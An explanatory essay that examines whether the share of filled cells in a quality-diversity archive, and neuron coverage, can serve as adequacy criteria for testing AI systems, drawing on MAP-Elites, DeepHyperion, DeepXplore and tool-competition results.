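# Does filling a quality-diversity archive show that an AI system was tested adequately?

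## Archives, cells and what an adequacy criterion must do

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that look for many different solutions to a problem, each the best of its kind. It grew out of evolutionary computation, in which a program improves a population of candidates by copying them with random changes and keeping the better copies. Much of the early work was in robotics, where engineers wanted a repertoire of body shapes or gaits. The same search can also test an existing AI system. The solutions are then test cases, and the best test case of its kind is the one that provokes the worst behaviour. According to Loria's *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page by a co-author of the best-known algorithm in the family, Meta used the approach to find adversarial prompts (inputs written to draw bad answers) for its language model Llama 3.

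Such a search produces a partly filled grid of test cases, called an archive. The share of cells filled is easy to compute, and testers often report it as if it measured how thorough the testing was. A rule that determines when testing is sufficient is called an adequacy criterion. Software engineers have argued for decades about which counts should serve as one, and more recently about neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. The question here is whether the share of filled cells is an adequacy criterion or only a number that a search can increase.

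### A lunar lander on a grid

Lunar Lander is a small simulated control problem in which a spacecraft starts at the top centre of the screen and has to land safely on a pad in the middle of the ground. A policy, here a trained neural network, chooses at each step whether to fire the left, right or main engine or to do nothing. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) searched for situations in which a freely available policy for this problem fails. They fixed the terrain and all randomness in the simulator, so each test case consisted of two numbers between −1000 and 1000, which set the force on the craft at the start. A test counted as a failure if the lander crashed or left the visible area.

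They sorted the tests by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. These two measurements are the descriptor, the features that decide which cell a test case falls into. Each axis had 50 divisions, which gives 2,500 cells. The budget was 5,000 tests, an average of two per cell.

The descriptor in this experiment describes what the policy did, not what the tester fed in. The tester chooses a starting force, then has to run the simulation to find out where and how fast the craft comes down. Filling the grid therefore takes a search, because the tester can't directly specify a test for a cell such as "far left, very fast".

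### How MAP-Elites fills the archive

Mazouni and colleagues found MAP-Elites to be the steadiest search. Mouret and Clune (2015) described it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, where the running example is finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. In testing, speed is replaced by severity, a number for how bad the resulting behaviour is, and the elite of a cell is the most severe test case found there so far. Pass or fail alone would not show whether the search was getting closer to a failure, so Mazouni and colleagues used the total reward that the policy collected during the landing and treated a lower reward as more severe.

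The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Seed: generate a batch of random test cases (1,000 of them in the lander experiment), run each one and put it in its cell.
2. Select: pick a filled cell at random, all with equal chance, and take its elite.
3. Mutate: copy that elite with a small random change, such as a slightly different starting force.
4. Run the system on the new test case.
5. Compute the descriptor and the severity from what happened.
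6. Place or replace: if the cell is empty, store the new test case there. If it already has an elite, the new test case takes over only if it is more severe. Otherwise discard it.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. Suppose the search slightly changes the force in a known test, and the craft now lands a little further to the right and a little faster, in a cell that no test has reached before. The search adds that test to the archive even if the landing was perfectly safe. Severity matters only when two tests fall in the same cell.

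A cell may still be empty when the search ends. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons. Either no input leads to that cell (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight), or the search missed an input that does, and the finished archive doesn't show which.

### Two numbers called coverage

The usual formula for coverage, which Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) write out in *DEI*, a paper on evolving programs with language models, is

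coverage = (number of cells that hold a test case) / (number of cells in the grid).

The QD-score adds up how good the elites are. With s(c) for the severity of the elite in cell c,

QD-score = sum of s(c) over all filled cells c.

*Quality Diversity* (2016), a paper from the University of Central Florida, made the score a standard measure. It also states the assumption behind both formulas, that all parts of the descriptor space are equally important. A cell for gentle touchdowns on the pad therefore counts as much as one for fast touchdowns at the edge of the screen.

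Neither formula has a term for failure. The grid below is a toy version of the lander grid, with five columns and five rows. Each number is the severity of the elite in that cell, from 0 to 1. A severity of 0.6 or more counts as a failure and is shown in bold. A dash marks a cell that no test has reached.

| Vertical speed at touchdown | Far left | Left | Pad | Right | Far right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
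| Very slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Medium | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.8** |
| Fast | – | **0.6** | 0.3 | **0.9** | – |
| Very fast | – | – | **0.8** | **1.0** | – |

Tests have reached 20 of the 25 cells, and 6 cells hold a failure. Visited coverage, the share of cells in which at least one valid test case has run, is 80%. Failure coverage, the share in which the search has found at least one failure, is 24%. An unqualified "coverage" figure in a report could be either. The QD-score is 8.3, of which 3.5 comes from the 14 harmless cells. An archive with only 12 filled cells, each holding a failure of severity 0.7, would score 8.4, so archives with 80% and 48% visited coverage can have almost the same QD-score.

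Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, plot what they call an archive profile: for each threshold t, the number of cells whose elite scores at least t. In the toy grid, this number is 20 at t = 0, 6 at t = 0.6 and 1 at t = 1. Visited coverage and failure coverage are two points on this curve, and Flageat and colleagues prove that the area under it is proportional to the QD-score. Failure coverage can be computed from the elites only if every failure outranks every pass on the severity scale. If the scale is accumulated reward, a safe landing that earned very little could in principle replace a crash in its cell.

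The measures do lead to different conclusions in practice. On the lander, Mazouni and colleagues report that MAP-Elites filled 14% more cells than random testing with the same budget, but 189% more cells containing a failure. The two methods look nearly alike if only filled cells are counted. Donaghy and Rastogi found that coverage and QD-score can rank archives in opposite orders. They evolved small programs that fight each other in a simulated computer memory. One language model working alone filled 63.0% of the grid with a QD-score of 20.46, while four copies of one model, working in parallel with the same total number of calls, filled 59.0% with a score of 29.85.

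### What testers ask of an adequacy criterion

In the 1970s, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what a set of tests must satisfy before success on it is evidence that a program is correct. Later definitions made this checkable. Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt define a coverage criterion as a rule, or collection of rules, that imposes specific requirements on a test set (quoted in Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*). Statement coverage, for example, requires the tests to execute every executable statement in the program at least once. *Test data adequacy measurement* (Zhu and Hall, 1993) made adequacy a matter of degree, defining it as a function that takes a specification, a program and a set of tests and returns how adequate the tests are. Their later survey with John May, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, names the objective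 measurement of test quality as one of the key issues in software testing.

Testers use such a criterion to measure a finished test set, often to compare it with another, and to decide when to stop testing. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) treats both the stopping decision and the measurement of quality as part of what adequacy means. Teaching notes from New Mexico State University describe a simple stopping rule in which adequacy is a value between 0 and 1, and testing ends once the test set reaches a threshold the tester has chosen. Mouret and Clune mention a similar rule for MAP-Elites, where the search could end once it has filled a certain percentage of the cells. Mazouni and colleagues instead stopped when their 5,000 tests had run out.

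The third use is as a target for generating tests. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that guesses which of two bottles its user wants while the user steers with a joystick. Their grid had the distance between the bottles on one axis and the noise in the user's steering on the other. They measured severity as the time the arm needed, up to a limit of ten seconds, and their stated objective was to fill as many cells as possible with severe scenarios. They found a failure they had not expected. When the two bottles were lined up one behind the other in front of the robot, the arm never reached the right one, even if the user steered almost perfectly. This is a good result for a test generator, but it does not show that the share of cells filled can be used to decide when to stop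 testing. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction for neural-network criteria, accepting that a measure may guide test generation well and still be useless as a stopping rule.

Using the lander archive as an adequacy criterion means treating each cell as a requirement to run at least one test that ends up in it. Visited coverage measures the share of these requirements that the tests meet. Failure coverage is unsuitable because reaching 100% would require the policy to fail in every cell, and a flawless policy would score 0% however long anyone tested it. Low failure coverage may come from a good system or a bad search.

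Even visited coverage fits less well than statement coverage does. A program's statements exist before testing starts, whereas the reachable cells depend on the policy. A policy that always brakes properly will never touch down very fast, so the bottom row of the grid stays empty because the policy is good. The textbook definition in Pezzè and Young (2007) also requires all the tests to pass, as well as a test for every requirement, so an archive with six failures cannot meet it, whatever its coverage. The developer would have to repair the policy and test again, but a retrained policy may land elsewhere from the same starting force, which would put the old tests in different cells.

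### Three properties of a coverage measure

Kim and colleagues list properties that a measure needs if testers are to track progress with it. Adding tests must never lower the measure f, so f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever test set Y contains test set X. The order in which the tests run must not affect the result. The measure also needs a known maximum, because without one testers can't express progress as a percentage and have no natural stopping point.

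Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower the value of Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion based on the variance of neuron outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The criterion's designers patched this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the ±10 tests run first, because the other two are ignored, but if the ±5 tests run first, the value goes to 25 and then to 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues saw the value drop by up to 10.42% depending on the order alone. Variance also has no upper limit.

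A count of visited cells in a fixed grid does much better. Once a test has run in a cell, that cell stays visited, the order of the tests doesn't affect the count, and the maximum is the number of cells. These advantages come from dividing a continuous space into cells, and archives without a grid can lose them. Some quality-diversity algorithms store a test case only if its descriptor lies further than a set distance from everything already stored, or if it beats its nearest neighbour, as Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*. If three equally severe tests have descriptors 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and the minimum distance is 1, the archive keeps two of them when they run in that order, but only one when the test at 0.6 runs first.

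Even on a grid, the maximum number of cells that can be filled is uncertain. Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that some input could fill, rather than by the total number of cells. Nobody knows how many cells could be filled, so they estimate it by counting every cell that any run of any algorithm has filled. In the toy grid, this would turn 20 out of 25 into 20 out of 20, or 100%. If another algorithm later filled two of the empty cells, the same tests would score 20 out of 22, about 91%. Software testers have a similar problem. In *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*, Gligoric, Groce and colleagues refer to satisfying 100% of the "feasible" requirements, which leaves open which ones are feasible.

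All of this assumes that a test case lands in the same cell each time it runs. Mazouni and colleagues ensured this by removing the randomness, while Flageat and colleagues kept it. They evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, ran each stored controller 50 more times, averaged the results and rebuilt the archive. Coverage fell by as much as 80%. Their archive held controllers rather than test cases, but testing a system that behaves differently from run to run poses the same difficulty, because the archive keeps whatever happened to score high once. Random search, which does not select for such results, lost less coverage.

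### Failures are countable, faults much less so

A failure is an observed wrong behaviour, such as a landing that ends in a crash. A fault is the underlying defect, and one fault may cause many failures. Testers want to find faults, because developers repair faults, but tests show only failures. In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace a crash to a few lines, change them, and see which other failures disappear. A trained policy has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from a large number of weights acting together. Retraining alters many of these weights at once, so if two failures disappear afterwards, that is weak evidence that they had a common cause.

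Papers use "fault" in different senses. Kim and colleagues note that in work on neural networks it can mean an adversarial example, any input that the network gets wrong, a coding error by the developer, or a badly set training parameter. Mazouni and colleagues use "faults" as shorthand for the test cases that trigger them, so they are counting failures in the sense used here.

In Mazouni and colleagues' lander experiments, MAP-Elites produced many more failing cells than random testing, yet the final states of the failed landings were closer together, by up to 30% on their measure of spread. The descriptor records only the first contact with the ground, and a lander that touches down away from the pad still has to glide over to it. They suggest that the craft touched down at many different places and then repeatedly hit the same edge of the terrain. If they are right, a large block of failing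 cells may come from a single weakness of the policy. A count of cells can also understate the number of faults, because each cell keeps only one test case. If two unrelated faults produce crashes in the same cell, only the more severe crash stays in the archive, and the other fault goes unrecorded unless it also causes failures in other cells. A count of cells could stand in for a count of faults only if all the test cases in one cell revealed the same faults, which testers call the uniformity assumption, and different cells revealed different faults.

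## The case that a filled archive shows thorough testing

One argument for treating filled cells as evidence of thorough testing is that empty cells show testers what they have missed. Suppose the archive for a classifier of handwritten digits has no test in the cell for thin digits that lean to the left. A tester can write a few such digits and see how the classifier handles them. A tester can't do the same with a list of neurons that no test has activated, because nobody knows what sort of digit would activate them. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the inside of the network. A descriptor requires only the input or the behaviour it causes, so an outside auditor who can run the system but can't inspect its internals can still fill the archive.

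### A robot with no plan for snow

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) made the general argument in *Situation coverage*, a technical report on testing autonomous robots. In one example, a delivery robot leaves an icy road to avoid a pile-up. It plans to skid to a halt on the grass, but snow covers the grass and the robot slides on towards a crowd of children.

Code coverage can miss this fault because no part of the code deals with snow. If the software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, tests in those three conditions can run all of its weather code without including snow. Testing every written requirement, known as requirements coverage, also misses the fault if nobody wrote a requirement about snow. Many faults in robots are failures to deal with a situation that appears in neither the code nor the specification. Alexander and colleagues therefore want testers to list the situations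 the world can produce and measure what share of them the tests include. They call this situation coverage.

A tester can forget snow as easily as a programmer can. Alexander and colleagues argue that people who write tests one by one tend to share the programmers' blind spots. They say that listing terrains, weather and road users and then combining them is a less direct way to produce tests, so testers are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistake. Somebody still has to list snow as a type of weather, but only once, and its combinations with pile-ups and crowds are then generated mechanically.

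They also argue that anyone who declares a robot adequately tested is already claiming that the tests covered an adequate range of situations, and that an explicit list at least lets other people check that claim.

### Sixty boxes at a junction

Their worked example is a simulated car at a junction. Roads can leave the junction in any of the four compass directions, which gives 15 possible shapes (2⁴ − 1, since there must be at least one road). The car can meet four kinds of road user: a car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle or a pedestrian. Requiring it to interact with each kind at each shape of junction gives 15 × 4 = 60 boxes. In the stricter version of the rule, a box counts only if the simulation shows that the car entered such a junction and had to react to such a road user, not just that both were somewhere on the map.

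If the car's software ignores the length of other vehicles, the car may turn right just as a lorry turns left, without allowing for the time the lorry needs to clear the junction. To fill the lorry boxes, the tester has to run cases that include some of the conditions for this failure. Alexander and colleagues concede that the boxes leave out speeds, timing and directions of travel, so a tester could fill all sixty without seeing the failure.

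They consider two obvious alternatives. Random generation will reach some situations only through unlikely combinations of choices, and even a generator that imitates real traffic will get the frequency of some rare situations wrong. Searching directly for difficult situations requires knowing what is difficult for the system, which comes close to knowing where the bugs are. If nobody can write a program that directly produces a test for each box, they suggest evolutionary search, which is how quality-diversity algorithms fill an archive.

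Alexander and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on any single coverage criterion, including their own, situation coverage, and call such criteria "particularly pernicious" when a computer generates tests from them. They compare situation coverage to the form of code coverage required by DO-178C, the standard for aviation software. They consider the rationale for that requirement flimsy but accept it because it is one part of a broader safety effort, and they want situation coverage to play the same supporting role. In an early experiment, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, it had only a very slight advantage over random testing, but Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) still used it as the basis for *SCALOFT*, a method for testing a drone in a mine.

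### DeepHyperion

In *DEEPHYPERION*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) present the first tool to apply MAP-Elites to testing deep learning systems. They call the archive a feature map, and they aimed to test as much of it as possible so that regions where the system misbehaves "are not left untested".

They tested two systems. One was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.8% accuracy on the standard test images. The other was a car in the BeamNG driving simulator, where a network uses images from the car's camera to predict the steering angle that will keep the car in its lane. DeepHyperion represents a digit by the control points of its curves and a road by points along its centre line. Moving these points slightly produces a new digit or a new road.

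The severity measure for digits is a difference between two confidences:

f = (confidence in the correct digit) − (highest confidence in any other digit).

If the network gives a "5" a confidence of 0.55 and its best alternative, "6", a confidence of 0.40, then f = 0.15. If a small change of shape turns these into 0.45 and 0.50, f falls to −0.05 and the network has misread the digit. For the car,

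f = minimum over the drive of (w/2 − d),

where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the middle of the lane. The value is w/2 for a car that never leaves the middle and negative for one that has crossed the edge. Lower values are more severe in both tasks, and every failure ranks above every pass, so the elites are enough to compute failure coverage.

Each archive had two features as its axes, such as the boldness and rotation of a digit, or the number of turns in a road and the car's average position in its lane. Zohdinasab and colleagues counted filled cells and "mapped misbehaviours", the cells with at least one failure. These are the numerators of visited coverage and failure coverage. They also measured how widely the failures spread over the archive. If M is the set of failing cells and dist(i, j) is the number of steps along rows and columns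 from cell i to cell j, then

misbehaviour sparseness = (1/|M|) × sum over i in M of the largest dist(i, j) for any j in M.

In the toy lander grid, the distances from the six failing cells to the failing cells furthest from them are 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, so the sparseness is the average, 26/6, or about 4.3. An archive with only two failures, in opposite corners of that grid, would score 8, so sparseness is hard to interpret without the number of failing cells. Coverage sparseness applies the same formula to filled cells.

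One competing tool was DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. The other was DLFuzz, which alters the pixels of existing images, guided by neuron coverage. DLFuzz can't change the shape of a road, so it was used only for the digit task. Each run lasted one hour for digits and ten hours for the car.

On digits, DeepHyperion filled up to eight times as many cells as the other tools and found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With rotation and boldness as the axes, it found failures in over 250 more cells than the next-best tool. On the car, with two features that describe the driving, it filled 111.8 cells on average and found failures in 53.4 of them, while DeepJanus found failures in about 5. Its failures were also significantly more spread out for all three pairs of digit features and four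 of the five pairs for the car.

The archive also helped to explain the failures. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues computed the share of all generated inputs that failed. The classifier was very likely to misread thin digits that leaned left. It also had trouble with bold fives when part of the stroke formed a circle, because they could pass for a six or a nine. A developer can act on these findings, for example by collecting more thin, left-leaning digits.

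The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of thoroughness. DeepHyperion was the only one of the three tools designed to fill cells, so comparing them by filled cells favoured it. DeepJanus also returned only a selection of the inputs it had generated, and the comparison did not count the cells that its discarded inputs had reached.

### Counting the discarded tests

Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) removed the second weakness in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, where they counted every input that each tool generated. They also introduced a new version of their own tool, DeepHyperion-CS. It picks the next elite at random, as ordinary MAP-Elites does, only half the time, and otherwise favours elites with a high contribution score:

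contribution score = (mutated copies that entered the archive) / (times the elite was selected).

If an elite's first copy succeeds and its second fails, its score falls from 1/1 to 1/2. A copy that fills an empty cell counts as a success, so the search partly rewards filling cells.

On digits, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells for every pair of features. With rotation and discontinuity (how broken up the strokes are) as the axes, it found over 120 more failing cells than the original tool. It also filled almost twice as many cells as the original and three times as many as DeepJanus. Across both tasks, it improved significantly on the original in failing cells for five of six feature pairs and in filled cells for four. Its largest advantage over outside tools on digits was threefold, down from eightfold, so part of the earlier gap probably came from the discarded inputs.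 New cells were still being filled when the hour ran out, so a tester watching the count would have had a reason to continue.

The car results give less support to the idea that more filled cells mean more failures. When its discarded inputs were counted, DeepJanus matched DeepHyperion-CS in the number of failing cells for two of the three feature pairs, even though it had filled fewer cells. A third rival, AsFault, which evolves dangerous roads, found almost no failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues suspect that it needs higher speeds and longer roads than their set-up allowed.

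They then sorted the training data of both systems into the same grids. For every pair of features, DeepHyperion-CS reached cells that the training data had left empty, and for one pair it filled up to 200% more cells than the training data did. The table gives the average number of cells in which the tool found a failure but the training data had shown none.

| System | Features | Cells with no training data | Cells where the system handled all the training data correctly |
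| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Discontinuity, boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits | Rotation, boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits | Rotation, discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Car | Lane position, steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Car | Lane position, number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Car | Steering variation, sharpest curve | 12.1 | 0.0 |

The third column is the best evidence here for taking empty cells seriously. The digit training set is large and was designed to be representative, yet it left gaps in which the classifier fails, and the grid made those gaps visible. But the fourth column shows that filled cells can also contain undiscovered failures. In about 61 cells of the first archive, the classifier read every training image correctly but misread a digit that the search found. A tester who stopped searching those cells once they were filled would have missed these failures. DeepHyperion-CS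 found them because it kept searching filled cells for more severe inputs, which visited coverage does not measure.

Zohdinasab and colleagues use filled cells to measure how thorough and adequate a set of tests is, and call feature maps "an intuitive approach for evaluating test set adequacy". They acknowledge that their tool might not find misbehaviours unrelated to the chosen features.

### Archives as a scoreboard

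Organisers of an annual competition for test generators soon adopted the same kind of grid. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) describes that year's contest, in which six tools generated roads meant to make a simulated car leave its lane. The organisers placed only the failing tests in a 10 × 10 grid, according to how many directions the road took and how much the steering varied in the 60 metres around the failure. A tool's coverage was the number of cells it reached divided by the number reached by at least one tool, and coverage made up 60% of its score. The rest depended on how quickly the tool generated tests and how many of its roads were valid.

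The grid affected the result. With one of the two driving programs, a tool called WOGAN caused the most failures, but many were alike. It reached about 46% of the cells, while AmbieGen reached about 58%. WOGAN was ahead on the other two parts of the score combined, so AmbieGen came first with this program because of its coverage. AmbieGen also won the competition overall.

A year later, the organisers ranked the tools by coverage alone, using four features with ten intervals each, which gives 10,000 cells (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, 2023). The winner, CRAG, also caused the most failures with both driving programs, so counting failures would have put the same tool first.

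*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes the following edition, in which the organisers reduced the grid's weight to one half and gave the other half to an algorithm that grouped similar failures into clusters. With one driving program, the tool OptAngle caused 167.2 failures per run, against 48.8 for AmbieGenVAE, but covered only 0.05 of the reached cells, against 0.13. The clusters ranked the tools in the same order as the grid did. Both methods used the same four features, so their agreement shows that the exact borders of the cells mattered little, but it doesn't show that the features were the right ones.

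These competitions used failure coverage to rank test generators, on a scale that depended on what the competing tools found. Nobody had to decide whether the car had been tested enough. In *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (2026), Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella nevertheless cite the 2022 and 2023 competitions as evidence that feature maps have proved extremely useful for "test adequacy assessment". Their tool, DeepTheia, takes its features from the inner layers of a neural network, sometimes the one under test, so its axes no longer have obvious names. Human assessors could still make sense of most of its groups of failures. In their work on the lunar lander, Mazouni and colleagues say more modestly that diversity can be seen as a form of test coverage.

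### What the argument needs

Filled cells can serve as an adequacy criterion only if, of two test sets of equal size, the one that fills more cells usually reveals more of the underlying defects. The DeepHyperion experiments and the competitions counted failures and failing cells, but nobody knew how many distinct defects caused them. Alexander and colleagues propose a more direct check: planting known faults in a system and seeing how well tests guided by situation coverage find them.

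The link between cells and faults also has to hold when a search is optimised to fill cells. If tests written for other reasons fill most of the grid, that may well be a sign of broad testing. But a search designed to fill the grid can reach the same coverage with the easiest test in every cell. Alexander and colleagues anticipated this problem when they warned of a "patchwork" of tests that each tick one box and are otherwise unchallenging. MAP-Elites offers some protection because it replaces mild tests with more severe ones, but an archive can have high visited coverage before many of those replacements have happened.

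Each cell must also group inputs that the system under test handles similarly, not just inputs that people describe similarly. Alexander and colleagues hold that a coverage criterion can't be convincing without reason to believe that the uniformity assumption is at least close to true. They suggest that this reason could come from experience of what has caused trouble in similar systems, an abstract model of the robot, or a systematic breakdown of its environment. Most of DeepHyperion's features came from people describing how digits and roads look. That makes the cells easy to name, but it is no reason to expect a neural network to treat all thin, left-leaning digits alike.

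## The case from neuron coverage that it is only a proxy

Neuron coverage counts parts of the network itself, so measuring it does not require anyone to describe digits or roads. This avoids the worry that people and networks group inputs differently. Researchers proposed neuron coverage in 2017 by analogy with code coverage and soon built tools to maximise it. By 2020, several experiments had found that higher neuron coverage did not mean better testing. The share of filled archive cells rests on a similar analogy, so the dispute over neuron coverage is its closest precedent.

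A neuron outputs a number for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, count a neuron as covered if at least one test drives that number above a threshold t. For a test set T and a network with the set of neurons N,

NC(T, t) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

The formula printed in their paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but their text makes clear that one test is enough. They usually rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. The toy example below has one layer of five neurons and two tests.

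| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With t = 0.5, test 1 covers neurons A and C and test 2 covers A and B, so together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. The same tests cover 80% with t = 0.2 and 40% with t = 0.75. Neuron D stays uncovered at every threshold, so a tester would look for an input that activates it.

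### DeepXplore

A bug in an ordinary program shows up only if a test runs the faulty code. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves for a single input value, which random tests will almost never include. Their neural network example is a classifier that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Ordinary test images rarely contain a red nose, so they would usually miss the error if the network mistook a clown for a car.

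The example is weaker than it looks because the error depends on two neurons being active together, while neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. Separate photographs of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without testing the clown.

Code coverage is useless for testing neural networks, because nearly the same code runs whatever the input. In each of the fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues tested, ten random inputs ran all the code but covered at most 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. The 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. If neuron coverage measures how much of what a network has learned is tested, this standard test set left a large part untested.

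In the DeepXplore results, the full test set for three networks that detect malicious PDF files covered 100% of the neurons. Starting from 2,000 documents in that test set, DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 erroneous behaviours for each network, which a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed.

There is some evidence that neuron coverage reflects variety in the inputs. In one of the digit networks, about 84 neurons were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. Adding an image of a new digit therefore tends to raise coverage more than adding another image of a digit already included.

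DeepXplore is also the name of their test generator. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all classify alike, and changes the input step by step to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original class) − λ₁ × (one chosen network's confidence in that class) + λ₂ × (output of a neuron not yet covered).

If the chosen network disagrees with the others, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the input by hand to find this out. The first two terms are for finding errors, and the last is for raising coverage. Setting λ₂ to 0 removes the coverage term, and Pei and colleagues compared results with and without it in three experiments on digits.

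| Experiment | Coverage term | Neuron coverage | Average distance from the original image | Disagreements found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | 69.4% | 237.9 | 871 |
| 1 | On | 70.6% | 283.3 | 776 |
| 2 | Off | 66.7% | 194.6 | 789 |
| 2 | On | 67.8% | 253.2 | 680 |
| 3 | Off | 68.9% | 170.8 | 734 |
| 3 | On | 70.2% | 182.7 | 658 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues still count the result in its favour, arguing that the search found more diverse errors instead of many copies of the same one. They measure diversity by distance from the original image. But in this experiment the search could only brighten or darken the whole image, so a greater distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. They may be right that the search found fewer copies of the same error, but they did not trace the disagreements to their causes.

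Other researchers refined the measure. A tool called DeepGauge introduced k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 and k is 5, tests with outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of its five sections. This is close to an archive, with neurons in place of descriptors. Other variants count outputs outside the training range, or neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues proposed four criteria modelled on MC/DC, a strict form of code coverage.

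### Was it the coverage that found the faults?

In a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues offered another explanation for the early successes. Their preliminary experiments suggested that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. They concluded that the reported fault detection probably came from the search for adversarial inputs rather than from high coverage.

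Suppose a tool alters images until a network misclassifies them. The altered images are unusual, so they activate neurons that are rarely active, which raises coverage. Coverage and the number of failures are then correlated because the search for errors increased both. The DeepXplore comparison fits this explanation, since DeepXplore found more disagreements with its coverage term switched off.

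Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, separated the two influences by varying how hard the search tried to raise coverage. They took two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that penalises uneven activity within a layer. For one of the attacks, the search then minimises

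α × (a loss that falls as the network errs) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of activity, summed over the layers).

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary attack. A larger λ pushes inactive neurons to activate, which raises coverage. They applied the attacks to sets of 100 images, with every class equally represented, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Six of the networks classified digits or small photographs, and two steered a car.

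They calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive, which they defined as 0.7 or more. Those two came from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the same network and attack had a correlation of −0.67.

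Raising coverage also had side effects. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how natural the images looked with two standard realism scores for generated images. Higher coverage went with clearly more natural images in 1 of 64 results and with less natural ones in 44. They also measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. The correlation between coverage and evenness was strongly positive in 3 of 64 results and negative in 21.

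In one demonstration of this, researchers took 300 images of digits, thirty of each digit, all of which the network read correctly, and changed them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network now labelled 45% of the images as eights. An eight activates more neurons than most other digits do, so making images look like eights to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

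The problem would remain even if every neuron stood for only one thing. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture with a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, and the one pattern in which every neuron is active is enough for full coverage.

This is strong evidence against neuron coverage as a target for a search, but weaker evidence against it as a measure of tests written for other reasons. The extra term competes with the attack, so we should expect some loss of success. The average success rate fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 35% at the highest setting, but a term rewarding some other property might have lowered it as much. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the objective of test generation.

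### Coverage and the quality of the retrained network

Developers usually repair a network by retraining it on the inputs it got wrong. If coverage measured the quality of tests, retraining with high-coverage tests should make a network harder to fool. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined this with 100 networks, 25 of them originals and 75 that they had retrained on adversarial examples from three attacks. They compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness, including the CLEVER score, which estimates the size of the smallest change to an input that can alter the network's answer. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how two measures rank the same networks.

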